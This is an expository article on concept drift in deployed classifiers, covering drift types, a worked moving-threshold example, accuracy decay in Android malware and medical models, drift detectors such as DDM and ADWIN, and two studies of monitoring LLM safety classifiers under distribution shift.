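# Concept drift in deployed classifiers and the reuse of past models in ensembles

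## What concept drift is and the forms it takes

Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between a predictive model's inputs and the outcomes it has to predict. For example, developers train a spam filter on old e-mails that people have marked as spam or legitimate, then use it on new ones. Spammers change their wording, some readers begin to treat a newsletter as junk, and the filter makes more mistakes although its code has not changed. Machine learning researchers have studied the problem since the 1980s, mostly on data that arrive continuously, such as card payments, sensor readings or clicks.

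### Classifiers, streams and ensembles

A classifier is a function that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an input. The input x is a list of measured values, such as the amount, time and country of a card payment. The label y might be "fraud" or "legitimate". A learning algorithm builds the classifier from examples, which are pairs (x, y) with known labels. In deployment, the classifier receives only x and predicts y. If nobody updates it after that, it is a fixed classifier, and everything it encodes about fraud dates from its training examples.

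A data stream delivers examples in time order and has no known end. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, describe learning from a stream as a loop of three steps: predict, diagnose, and update. The current model predicts the label of a new input. When the true label arrives later, it shows whether the prediction was right, and the algorithm can then use the labeled example to update the model. The wait for the true label varies widely. A forecaster of food sales gets it almost at once, as Žliobaitė, Pechenizkiy and Gama note in *An overview of concept drift applications*, while a bank that predicts bankruptcy within a year has to wait out the year. In some applications the true label never arrives.

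Some algorithms update after every example, while others update after each chunk, a batch of consecutive examples (say 500). A larger chunk gives the algorithm more to learn from, but it delays the update and is more likely to contain examples from both before and after a change.

The same loop also allows test-then-train evaluation, or prequential evaluation, in which the model predicts each example or chunk before training on it. Every example therefore tests a model that has not yet seen its label, so no separate test set is needed. The result is a curve of accuracy over time, which can make a model look better than it is when consecutive labels tend to repeat.

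An ensemble is a set of classifiers, called members, that vote on each prediction. In simple majority voting all votes count equally, while in weighted voting each vote counts in proportion to the member's weight, which usually reflects its accuracy on recent examples. Suppose two members with weight 0.3 each vote "legitimate" and a third with weight 0.9 votes "fraud". Majority voting gives "legitimate", but weighted voting gives "fraud", by 0.9 to 0.6. In a data stream, members are often trained on data from different periods, so the weights determine how much each period influences the prediction.

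### The two parts of a concept

In *Characterizing Concept Drift*, Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) follow Gama and colleagues in defining a concept as a probability distribution, P(x, y), the probability that input x occurs with label y. They explain that older definitions, which treat a concept as a set of objects or a rule that gives each input one label, fail for many real tasks because identical inputs can have different labels. For example, two patients with the same test results may have different diseases. Concept drift occurs between times t and u if P differs between them.

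The distribution splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x)

P(x) is the distribution of inputs, and P(y | x) is the probability of each label given the input. Gama and colleagues illustrate how each can change with the example of a property news reader who wants an apartment, so articles about dwelling houses are relevant and articles about holiday homes are not. Virtual drift is a change in P(x) but not P(y | x), as when the news portal gets a new editor and the writing style changes but the same subjects remain relevant. Real drift is a change in P(y | x), as when the reader buys a house and starts planning holidays, so the same articles arrive but their correct labels flip.

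A third possibility is a change in class proportions, written P(y). For example, a crisis may bring more articles on dwelling houses and fewer on holiday homes, so a larger share of the stream is relevant. Webb and colleagues point out that this is not an independent kind of change, because P(y) cannot change unless P(x) or P(y | x) does too. Whether P(y | x) changes depends on how cleanly the inputs separate the classes. For the property reader, the subject of an article determines its label, so only P(x) changes. In contrast, suppose a symptom appears in 80% of flu patients and 10% of everyone else. When 10% of a clinic's visitors have flu, a visitor with the symptom has flu with probability 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. When 30% of visitors have flu, the probability is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or 77%. The symptom is as common in each group as before, but the better guess for a patient who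 has it has changed from "no flu" to "flu".

The names for types of drift vary more between papers than the formulas do. Gama and colleagues list several meanings that earlier authors gave to "virtual drift", and Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, define real drift through P(x | y) instead of P(y | x). Formulas are therefore a safer basis than names for comparing papers.

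### A threshold that moves

The error that drift causes is easy to calculate for a small artificial stream based on one from Street and Kim's *A streaming ensemble algorithm (SEA) for large-scale classification* (2001). The version in *Concept Drift Adaptation by Exploiting Historical Knowledge* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2017) has three inputs. Two of them, x1 and x2, fall uniformly between 0 and 10, so every example is a random point in a square of area 100. The third is pure noise. The label is positive when x1 + x2 is at most a threshold θ, which takes the values 10, 7, 3, 7, 10, 13, 16 and 13 in turn.

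For θ up to 10, the positive region is a triangle in the lower left corner with area θ²/2. At θ = 10 it covers 50% of the square, and a classifier that has learned the line x1 + x2 = 10 is perfect. When θ drops to 7, the positive region shrinks to 24.5%. The fixed classifier still labels everything below the old line as positive, so it is wrong on the band between the two lines, which covers 50 − 24.5 = 25.5% of the square, and accuracy falls to 74.5%. At θ = 3 the positive region is only 4.5%, the band covers 45.5%, and accuracy is 54.5%. A classifier with threshold a misclassifies |a² − b²|/200 of the inputs when the true threshold is b and neither exceeds 10. Above 10, the positive region covers 100 − (20 − θ)²/2 percent of the square, and the error is still the difference between the areas of the learned and true positive regions.

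| True θ | Positive share | Accuracy of a model learned at θ = 10 | at θ = 7 | at θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 100% | 74.5% | 54.5% |
| 7 | 24.5% | 74.5% | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 54.5% | 80% | 100% |
| 13 | 75.5% | 74.5% | 49% | 29% |
| 16 | 92% | 58% | 32.5% | 12.5% |

At θ = 7 the fixed classifier is worse than its accuracy suggests. All its errors are false alarms, and only 49% of the inputs it labels positive are actually positive. Always answering "negative" would be 75.5% accurate, one point better. The bottom rows show that an old model can also do worse than a coin toss. The model learned at θ = 3 gets only one input in eight right when θ is 16.

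So far P(x) has stayed uniform and all the drift has been real. Virtual drift changes P(x) but not the correct label for any point, so it doesn't affect the accuracy of a perfect classifier, but few classifiers are perfect. Suppose the true threshold is 10 and the classifier has learned 9. It misclassifies 9.5% of uniform inputs. If the inputs then shift to the square where both values lie between 4 and 6, 37.5% of them fall in the strip between the two thresholds, and the error rate nearly quadruples even though the rule hasn't changed.

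Virtual drift can raise a classifier's error, although Aguiar and Cano (2023), in *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams*, write that it does not impair learning models. Webb and colleagues tested its effect on 100 artificial streams with five inputs of three values each. Each of the 243 possible combinations had a single correct label, and only the frequencies of the combinations changed, after 100,000 examples. The error of most of the tree-based learners jumped, and it jumped more when the shift was larger. After a large shift, however, those learners often ended up more accurate than they would have been without one. The researchers attribute this to combinations that were too rare to learn before the shift and became common after it. They ran the comparison for a million further examples with one classic tree learner, and at the end the shifted stream had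 the lower error in 126 cases and the unshifted one in 75. They call the results preliminary, and the task suited decision trees, but the initial jump in error is enough to refute the claim that virtual drift is harmless.

The two kinds of drift also call for different responses. According to *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026), virtual drift requires a model to extend to new regions of the input space without contradicting what it has already learned, whereas real drift invalidates past knowledge. Discarding the old model may therefore make sense under real drift, but under virtual drift it throws away rules that are still correct.

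### How a drift unfolds

Drifts also differ in how the new concept replaces the old one. In sudden drift the switch is immediate, with θ at 10 for one example and 7 for the next. Gama and colleagues describe a chemical plant that replaces a sensor with one calibrated differently. In gradual drift the two concepts alternate and the new one becomes steadily more common, as when a reader's interest moves from houses to holiday homes but keeps returning to houses. In incremental drift the concept passes slowly through intermediate stages, as when a sensor wears out and loses precision.

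Gradual and incremental drift are easy to confuse, since both can produce the same gentle decline in accuracy. Take the move from 10 to 7 again. Halfway through a gradual drift, half the examples follow the old threshold and half the new one, and the classifier fixed at 10 scores about 87%. Halfway through an incremental drift θ is 8.5, and the same classifier scores about 86%. But in the incremental case a classifier that tracked θ would be perfect at every moment. In the gradual case no classifier based on these inputs can beat 87% at the halfway point, because a point with x1 + x2 = 8 is positive one time and negative the next. Webb and colleagues write this mixture as

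P at time t = (1 − f) P(old) + f P(new)

where f rises from 0 to 1 over the transition. They call it probabilistic drift and reserve "gradual" for any sufficiently slow change. *When to Retrain* (2026), a recent study of update policies, uses "gradual" for a continuous interpolation between two concepts, which is closer to what others call incremental.

A single anomalous example is an outlier and requires no adaptation. Webb and colleagues use "blip drift" for a brief run of examples from a different concept, such as an online shop's sales on Cyber Monday. A system that adapts to the blip may lose accuracy the next day unless it can restore the earlier model.

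Drift can also be local. Gama and colleagues mention spammers who adopt phrases such as "Facebook support" that used to mark legitimate mail, which changes the rule for only a small subset of messages. In the threshold example, moving the threshold from 10 to 7 also leaves the correct label unchanged on 74.5% of the square.

All these types are idealisations. Most definitions assume stable periods with drift in between, though Webb and colleagues themselves call this assumption questionable for many streams. Read and Žliobaitė add that very little research has shown which kinds of drift occur in practice.

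### Causes

Žliobaitė and colleagues trace drift to four sources: opponents, personal preferences, changes in the population, and environments too complex for any model to capture fully. The clearest case is opponents such as fraudsters and spammers, who deliberately change their behaviour to get past a filter. Microbes also adapt, though without intent, when they develop resistance to an antibiotic. In a hospital, this drift tends to be local because resistance may spread along patients' path through the building.

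Changes in the population usually take longer to show. In credit scoring, which estimates whether a borrower will default, models can fall far behind these changes. According to Žliobaitė and colleagues, a bank may take 9 to 18 months to develop a scoring model from two or more years of past records, and it commonly keeps the model for over five years. The data behind a lending decision can therefore be more than eight years old. During the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, many institutions were still scoring applicants with models from the early 2000s.

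New products and equipment have similar effects. Webb and colleagues give the example of credit cards with chips. As customers received the new cards, the kinds of fraud that were still possible changed, and the drift stopped once everyone had a chip. A plant's quality model may no longer fit after the plant changes its supplier of raw materials. Policy can change the label itself, as when a new tax law redefines which taxpayers count as compliant. In such cases the operator may know about the change in advance. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) treats this as a separate problem, in which the operator uses the revised rule to work out which old labels no longer hold, instead of waiting for errors to accumulate.

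Different causes can produce similar changes in the data. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal et al., 2026) compares two medical cases. In one, patients develop resistance to a drug and its effect weakens. In the other, the drug's effect stays the same but the mix of patients changes. Sicker patients are more likely to receive the drug and less likely to recover, so a change in how sick the patients are alters the observed link between treatment and recovery. If nobody recorded severity, the observational data alone cannot show that the drug's effect stayed the same.

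Seasons and daily routines are the last large group of causes. Sun and colleagues tested several ensembles on click data from the Chinese company Tencent, split into two chunks per day, and saw accuracy swing between almost 100% and roughly 50% from one half-day to the next. They attribute the swing to different habits in working and leisure hours.

### Concepts that return

Such cycles produce recurring drift, in which an earlier concept comes back. Gunasekara, Pfahringer and colleagues, in *Recurrent Concept Drifts on Data Streams*, classify recurring drift by its timing and by how closely the returning concept matches the earlier one. Recurrence is periodic when it follows a regular schedule, as the seasons do. It is random when it has no discernible pattern. For example, the operators of an industrial mill may go back to an earlier way of regulating it whenever conditions demand. In semi-periodic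 streams, some concepts return on a schedule and others do not.

A concept may also return only in part, which is called partial recurrence. For example, a shop's Christmas buying patterns might return for toys but not for travel. In evolving recurrence, the concept changes a little each time it returns. Holiday fraud might come back every December with slightly newer tricks, and after enough years a model trained on the first December would be of little use.

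Whether a predictable cycle counts as drift is open to dispute. Read and Žliobaitė reserve the word for unforeseeable change, so they treat the yearly arrival of summer heat as part of the concept. If the date or the temperature explains the cycle, the designer can include it among the inputs, and a single classifier can learn the rule for all seasons. This approach fails when the inputs omit the cause. Gunasekara and colleagues cite a system that estimated air quality from neighbouring sensors without any data on wind, traffic or heating, so the inputs could not explain why the relation between the sensors kept shifting.

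For hidden cycles, the threshold example suggests another approach, which is to keep old models for reuse. When θ returns from 7 to 10, the classifier from the first period is immediately perfect again, with no new labels. A single model that has followed the stream to θ = 7 starts the new period at 74.5% accuracy and has to relearn the old boundary from new examples. Three of the eight periods in the sequence of Sun and colleagues repeat an earlier threshold, so a system that had kept its earlier models could have reused them.

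An ensemble that keeps past models must also weight them appropriately. Suppose it holds the models for θ = 10, 7 and 3 and takes a simple majority vote. At least two of them vote "positive" only when x1 + x2 is at most 7, so the ensemble makes the same predictions as the θ = 7 model. When θ returns to 10, the ensemble scores 74.5%, although the θ = 10 model is perfect. To recover full accuracy, that model needs more weight than the other two combined, and the ensemble has to identify it from the new period's data.

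## Measuring how much accuracy a deployed classifier has lost

An operator with dated, labelled records can measure how fast a classifier loses accuracy by training it on an early period and then, without updating it, testing it on each later period. Many evaluations instead shuffle all the records and set some aside at random for testing. That puts examples from the same months into both sets, so the result measures only how the classifier performs on periods it was trained on.

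### Testing on later periods

Testing a classifier on data shuffled across time can hide a large loss of accuracy. *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)* describes a model that predicts whether a hospital infection resists all antibiotics. Trained and tested on shuffled data from 2020 to 2023, the model reached an AUROC of 0.924. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. On patients from 2024, the same model scored 0.586. There were only 60 of these patients, and the 95% interval runs from 0.468 to 0.695, but even the upper end is far below 0.924.

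Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, arrange such tests in a grid. They divide the data into periods and train one model on everything up to the end of each period. Then they test every model on every period:

M(i, j) = performance on period j of the model trained on all data up to period i

They hold back 30% of each period so that tests on past periods also use examples the model was not trained on. Each row of the grid shows one frozen model's performance over time, which may fall because the model has aged or because the later period is harder for any model. Each column compares models of different ages on the same test period, which isolates the effect of age.

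Holzinger and Colletti applied the grid to school portraits from 1905 to 2013, product reviews, and abstracts of scientific papers. Models that relied on fine local detail scored highest within their training period and then declined fastest. Large pretrained networks, which the researchers left unchanged except for a small final layer, started lower and declined more gradually. The model that scores highest on a shuffled test may therefore be a poor choice for a classifier that must run for years without updates.

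The rule against shuffling applies to the final test, but not necessarily to validation data, the part of the training period that developers set aside for choosing settings. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) reports that splitting off validation data by time generally gives worse results on tabular data than splitting it off at random. When developers reserve the newest months for validation, the model trains only on older ones, and settings chosen on a single slice of time may suit that slice too closely.

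### Twelve years of Android malware

The steepest well-documented decline comes from malware detection. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,008,381 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with none from 2015. The labels come from VirusTotal, which runs each file through many antivirus engines. An app counted as malware if at least four engines flagged it and as benign if none did, and the researchers discarded apps flagged by one to three. They described each app by 4,561 yes/no features, such as whether it requests the user's location or contains a particular web address.

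They trained four kinds of classifier on apps from 2013 and 2014, leaving out the last month of each year. The first test set was those two months, the second was 2016 and 2017, and the third was 2018 to 2025. The table gives the results for LightGBM, which builds a series of decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged apps that are malware, with recall, the share of malware that the classifier flags.

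F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | Benign apps flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 97.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% | 85.8% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% | 83.9% |

Almost all the errors were malicious apps that the classifier missed. It went from missing one malicious app in 58 to nearly two in three, while its false alarms halved. An operator relying on complaints about wrongly blocked apps would have concluded that the product was improving. Accuracy is also a poor guide, because it fell by only 14 points while recall fell by 62. The other three kinds of classifier ended with F1 scores between 41.9% and 47.6%, so choosing one of them would not have prevented the loss.

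These averages cover years that differ widely. The standard deviation of F1 is 28 points in the second period and 27 in the third. The second period has only two years, so an average of 59.5 with that spread means F1 was roughly 88% in 2016 and 31% in 2017. F1 was higher from 2019 to 2022 than in 2018, then dropped sharply between 2023 and 2024. A classifier's age alone is therefore a weak predictor of its accuracy in a given year.

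The mix of classes explains part of the spread. Haque and colleagues aimed for 50,000 malicious and 50,000 benign apps per year, and most years come reasonably close. But they could not find enough malware for some years, and 2025 has only 23 malicious apps among 44,663. F1 depends heavily on this mix, because when malware is rare even a low false alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct detections. If the classifier had kept its original error rates, missing 1.7% of malware and flagging 2.7% of benign apps, its F1 would still have been only about 55% on the 2024 mix and 4% on the 2025 mix.

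The share of malware missed does not depend on the mix of malicious and benign apps, so it is the better measure of decay here. Its weakness is that the average across years gives the 23 malicious apps of 2025 the same weight as the 41,648 of 2022.

Unreliable labels are unlikely to explain the drop in F1. The researchers repeated the test once for each number of engines from 4 to 13, keeping only the malware that exactly that many engines had flagged. LightGBM's F1 was at least 69% on the training years in every repeat and never above 25% on later years.

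Malware comes in families, groups of apps that share code or behaviour. Haque and colleagues used an automatic tool to sort the apps into families and counted how many of each year's families had appeared in an earlier year of the dataset. The last column of the table gives the share of malicious apps that the tool could not group with any others.

| Year | Malware among all apps | New families | Returning families | Returning share | Malware outside any group |
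|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 45% | 91 | 140 | 61% | 5% |
| 2016 | 41% | 179 | 196 | 52% | 13% |
| 2017 | 22% | 88 | 119 | 57% | 42% |
| 2018 | 38% | 153 | 220 | 59% | 52% |
| 2019 | 46% | 259 | 376 | 59% | 45% |
| 2020 | 45% | 141 | 447 | 76% | 66% |
| 2021 | 44% | 43 | 252 | 85% | 84% |
| 2022 | 48% | 161 | 490 | 75% | 60% |
| 2023 | 15% | 37 | 187 | 83% | 75% |
| 2024 | 1.6% | 14 | 50 | 78% | 79% |
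| 2025 | 0.05% | 1 | 7 | 88% | 61% |

In every year, more than half the malware families had appeared before, and from 2020 onwards at least three quarters had. This suggests that knowledge of past malware should remain somewhat useful, but part of the rise is automatic because the list of known families grows every year. A classifier trained on data from 2013 and 2014 can have learned at most the 304 families from those two years, and only ten families appear in every year up to 2024.

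A returning family may also have changed. The researchers compared the features of those ten families from year to year. Most were stable, but three (umpay, fakeapp and dnotua) fluctuated strongly, especially around 2017 and 2018. Meanwhile, ungrouped apps rose from 5% of malware to more than half. But novelty alone cannot explain the missed malware, because F1 was higher in 2021, when 84% of malicious apps were ungrouped, than in 2018, when 52% were.

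Rates of decay differ on other malware data. On an older Android collection that ends in 2018, LightGBM's F1 fell from 86% to 67% within about a year and then levelled off at 68%. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) cites an Android classifier whose F1 dropped from 0.99 to 0.76 in six months. It also cites a suggestion by the creators of the Windows malware dataset EMBER2024 that the dataset's features resist drift because they change little over time.

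### Small losses in medicine

Some classifiers lose little accuracy over time. The Hong Kong study *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* used the column comparison described above, training one model on each year from 2008 to 2017 and testing all ten on patients admitted in 2018. The model trained on 2008 data had an AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for the model trained on 2017 data. The highest AUROC, 0.881, came from the model trained on 2013 data. Unlike malware authors, patients do not change to escape a prediction, and the physical signs of a dying patient change little from one decade to the next.

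A classifier's AUROC can hold steady while its predicted risks become less accurate, because AUROC measures only how well the model ranks cases. If every predicted risk doubles, the ranking is unchanged but the predictions are wrong. Calibration, the match between predicted and actual frequencies, can therefore drift by itself. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* froze a screening score in 2015 and applied it to surveys up to 2023. AUROC was 0.859 at the start and stayed between 0.852 and 0.860. But the surveys recorded only 82.5 suicide attempts for every 100 predicted in 2017, and 102 for every 100 in 2021.

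*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a model trained on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 to predict who would need admission, and simulates its use from 2018 to 2023. The model's AUROC and accuracy were both slightly higher in the simulation than in training (AUROC was 0.875 against 0.860). But its average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42, which is a serious problem for a hospital that plans its beds from such predictions.

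In the same simulation, the frozen model's AUROC had risen, but a version retrained every half-year reached 0.893, nearly two points higher. Comparing the frozen model only with its own past would miss this gap, which an operator can close by updating the model.

### Monitoring with labels

The operator of a deployed classifier wants an alarm soon after accuracy drops. In *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022) divide most drift detectors into those that track the classifier's errors and those that compare the distributions of old and new data. Error tracking responds only when performance changes, which is an advantage, but it requires true labels that arrive quickly.

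The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which dates from 2004, treats each prediction as a coin flip that comes up "error" with some fixed probability. After n labelled examples, let p be the share of errors so far. Its standard deviation is

s = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If the concept is stable, p settles down and s shrinks as n grows. DDM remembers the values of p and s at the moment when their sum was smallest and calls them p_min and s_min. It issues a warning when p + s exceeds p_min + 2 s_min, and an alarm when

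p + s > p_min + 3 s_min

Suppose a classifier has made 100 errors in 1,000 examples. Then p_min is 0.10, s_min is √(0.09/1,000) = 0.0095, and the alarm level is 0.10 + 3 × 0.0095 = 12.8%. Drift then raises the error rate by 25.5 points to 35.5%, the same increase as when the threshold moved from 10 to 7 in the earlier example. After 80 more examples there are about 28 new errors, so p is 128/1,080 = 11.9%, s is 1.0%, and p + s is 12.9%, just above the alarm level. If the error rate had risen only to 15%, the alarm would have taken about 700 examples.

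Because p averages over the whole history, a long stable period delays the alarm. After 10,000 examples at 10% error, DDM needs about 240 new examples to detect the same severe drift, and after 100,000 it needs about 750. DDM can also raise a false alarm early in a stream. It usually waits for 30 examples before it can raise an alarm, but if all 30 predictions are right, p_min and s_min are both zero and the next error triggers it. A classifier with a true error rate of 10% has a 4% chance of getting the first 30 right.

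ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, avoids the dependence on the whole history. It keeps a window of recent results, with 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, and checks the ways of cutting the window into an older and a newer part. If the two parts have average error rates that differ by more than chance allows, it drops old results until no such difference remains. For an older part of n₀ results and a newer part of n₁, the basic version of the limit is

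ε = √( (1/2)(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) ln(4n/δ) )

where n = n₀ + n₁ and δ is the false alarm probability that the operator accepts at each step, often 0.002. Small parts give a large limit, so a short run of bad luck does not count as drift. Implementations usually replace this formula with a tighter one that takes the variance of the results into account. They also summarise the window in blocks of increasing size, so memory use grows only with the logarithm of its length.

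With δ = 0.002, the basic formula gives the following delays for the jump from 10% to 35.5% error, assuming errors arrive at exactly their average rate.

| Stable examples before the drift | New examples until DDM's alarm | New examples until ADWIN's alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80 | 130 |
| 10,000 | 240 | 130 |
| 100,000 | 750 | 150 |

DDM detects drift faster early in a stream, while ADWIN is faster later on. ADWIN's conservative limit can cause it to miss mild drift. If the error rate rises from 10% to 15% after only 1,000 stable examples, the change never exceeds the limit, however long the new concept lasts, because the older part of the window is too small to estimate the original error rate precisely enough. After an alarm, ADWIN's shortened window provides an up-to-date estimate of the error rate, which helps in deciding how to retrain.

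Both delays are measured in labelled examples. If an operator labels one prediction in ten, collecting 80 labelled examples takes 800 predictions, and any wait for the labels adds to the delay. In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026) consider error-based detectors of limited use against malware because reliable verdicts on new files often take a long time.

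### Monitoring without labels

Without labels, an operator can still check whether the inputs or the classifier's scores have changed. A common tool is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. It compares a reference sample of scores with a recent window by finding, at every possible value, the share of each sample that lies at or below it. The largest gap between the two shares is the test statistic, which ranges from 0 for identical samples to 1 for samples that do not overlap. For inputs with many features, one of the methods Kalný and colleagues use is to train a second classifier to tell last period's examples from this period's. If its AUROC is near 0.5, the two periods look alike.

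The threshold example shows the limit of all such tests. When θ drops from 10 to 7, the inputs stay uniform over the square. The fixed classifier gives each point the same score as before, so the distribution of its scores does not change, and it still labels half the inputs positive. Its accuracy nevertheless falls from 100% to 74.5%. Everything the operator can compute without labels is a function of the inputs, and the inputs have the same distribution before and after the change, so even a refined test would detect the change only by chance.

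Virtual drift, which changes only the inputs, can produce the opposite error. Suppose θ stays at 10 but both values of every input now lie between 0 and 4. The share of positive predictions jumps from 50% to 100%, which gives a KS statistic of 0.5, and any reasonable test raises an alarm, although the classifier is still always right. Bayram and colleagues give this as the main weakness of detectors that compare distributions. An alarm raised without labels is therefore a reason to collect labels, but it cannot measure how much accuracy was lost.

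Alharbi and Syed have designed a test of how often such alarms coincide with real losses of accuracy in Windows malware classifiers. The test compares each week's files and scores with a fixed reference period. They will measure whether, at the same false alarm rate, the alarms come earlier than those of a monitor that tracks performance.

### Two studies of safety classifiers

Companies that offer chatbots often run a safety classifier alongside the language model to flag harmful prompts or replies. Users keep finding new ways to phrase requests, and true labels rarely arrive in real time, so these classifiers are good candidates for label-free monitoring.

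In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a KS monitor on four safety classifiers: two small fine-tuned encoders, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two much larger language models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five altered sources, such as paraphrased harmful requests or public jailbreak prompts. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first scores of the stream. Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams without any change and set the alarm level at a value that only 3% of them exceeded. The experiment had 800 runs, with 20 random seeds for each combination of classifier, altered source and window size.

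The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 cases. Leong counted 694 of them (86.8%) as detections, because the alarm came after the change and the monitor raised none on a parallel stream without any change. The other 106 were failures of specificity. With the shorter window, the average delay was 39.7 prompts, but it varied with the classifier. Detecting paraphrased requests took 28 prompts with DeBERTa's scores, 70 with Llama Guard's and 86 with ShieldGemma's. An alarm level that suits one classifier may therefore be wrong for another.

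These figures come from an easy setting, where traffic switches abruptly from harmless to mostly harmful. Even a classifier that flagged every harmful prompt correctly would have triggered the alarm, because its scores would have jumped. Leong states that the test measures a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. In one of the five sources, the harmful text sat inside long passages, and the software cut every text to 1,000 characters, so the classifiers scored only harmless padding for two thirds of those examples. The monitor still raised alarms on the streams from this source.

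Ordinary variety in traffic also triggered false alarms. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from several sources, including chat, code and creative writing, the false alarm rate for DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm threshold on a representative sample of this mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. An operator who calibrates a monitor on clean training data should expect many more false alarms than planned.

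Leong's repair after an alarm uses conformal prediction, which gives each input a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. The method scores calibration examples with known labels by how little probability the classifier gave the correct label, then sets a cutoff that 90% of these scores fall below. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score is below the cutoff. If new data resemble the calibration data, the set contains the true label about 90% of the time, a share known as coverage. When the set does not contain exactly one label, the system abstains, for example by passing the case to a person.

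After a shift, the calibration examples no longer represent the traffic. The repair gives more weight to the examples that resemble the new inputs. The weights come from a simple logistic regression that separates old inputs from new ones, so the repair needs no new labels. This step failed silently for three of the four classifiers. The regression had only a few hundred prompts, each represented by 768 to 4,096 numbers from inside the classifier. With so many dimensions, it separated old from new perfectly and gave every calibration example the same minimum weight, which is almost the same as no reweighting.

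On paraphrased requests, Llama Guard's coverage fell from 89% to about 17%, and the repair added 1.5 points. Only DeBERTa recovered substantially, from 39.5% to 78.5%. Compressing the representation to 32 dimensions before the repair helped the two large models on the jailbreak prompts, where Llama Guard's coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5%. Leong did not test the compression on the other sources or measure how often the system abstained. The abstention rate matters because a system that puts both labels in every set has perfect coverage but never chooses between them.

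In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) monitor estimates of whether the classifier's verdicts are correct instead of its raw scores. They train two small models, called probes, on the internal state of the classifier, Llama Guard 3. One probe is for prompts and replies that the classifier passes as safe, and the other is for those it blocks. Each estimates the probability that the verdict agrees with the operator's written policy, and is trained on labels from another language model that applies the policy. If the estimate falls below 0.5, the system reverses the verdict. The monitor counts how often the estimates fall below 0.5 and below 0.95, and raises an alarm when low values become persistently more common than in a drift-free reference period.

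The monitor assumes that its probability estimates are accurate for current traffic, in which case their average equals the share of correct verdicts. Drift can make the estimates inaccurate, so they may stay high while the verdicts get worse. The monitor can detect drift that makes the classifier's internal state look more like it did during past mistakes, but it would miss a policy change that leaves the traffic the same, for the reason given in the threshold example.

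Sandoval and Topcu withheld ten categories of harm from the training of the internal probes. They then mixed one category at a time into recorded traffic, raising its share steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The probe-based monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%, reached after roughly 7,300 items. It also raised 14 false alarms in 90 runs without drift. A plain KS test on the classifier's scores also detected all 100 cases, slightly later, at a median share of 13.4%, but with no false alarms. A third method, which estimates accuracy from the classifier's confidence, raised an alarm in all 90 drift-free runs because the share of low-confidence items had moved from 6.1% to 7.3% in ordinary traffic.

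In this study, the operator responds to an alarm by labeling 300 recent items, retraining the probes, and checking them on another 300. The update passes if the rates at which the system catches violations and blocks harmless content are each no more than five points worse than before the drift. If it fails, the operator may label more, up to 1,200 items for training. Under this limit, 79 of 100 cases passed, 64 of them at the first attempt. With all the available data, 87 passed.

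Of the 79 updates that passed the check, 44 raised the share of violations caught, 27 left it unchanged and 8 lowered it. The median gain was 1.4 points. The check is also noisy because a set of 300 items contains few violations. The measured share has a standard error of three to seven points, about as large as the tolerance. In one case that had failed every attempt, the researchers retrained the classifier. When they tested on 2,820 items, the original classifier with retrained probes passed as well, so the failure was at least partly due to the small size of the check.

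The most serious failures appeared when one drift followed another. Sandoval and Topcu ran five sequences in which each repaired category became part of the reference traffic before the next arrived. The sequences had 4, 3, 3, 2 and 0 successful repairs. Three ended when a repair failed, and two ended when a new category raised no alarm. In one of those two, earlier harmful categories already made up more than half of the reference traffic, and the new category no longer stood out. Without an alarm the operator collects no labels, so nobody can tell whether the classifier handled the new category correctly.

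A small random sample of labels, collected on a schedule whether or not an alarm has sounded, closes this gap. With 300 labels a week, an operator can estimate an error rate of 10% to within about 3.4 points either way. Detecting a large loss takes far fewer labels. In the threshold example, where no test on inputs or scores can work, 20 random labels would reveal at least one error with a probability of 99.7%. Because that classifier had been perfect, a single error is enough to show that something has changed.

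## Updating without old models: retraining, windows and resets

When an operator finds that a classifier is losing accuracy, the simplest remedy is to train a new one on newer labelled examples and discard the old one. A method that stores past models has to perform better than this to justify the extra storage and computation.

### Six simple methods

The simple methods differ in when they train and on which examples. Scheduled retraining builds a new model at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has changed, while retraining on an alarm waits until a drift detector signals a change. A sliding window trains on the most recent w labelled examples and drops the oldest as each new one arrives. A reset discards the model and its data at an alarm and starts again from new examples only. An operator can also train on all data so far. Replay is a compromise that trains on the newest data plus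 a small sample of older data. Real systems combine these methods, for example by retraining every month on the last six months of data.

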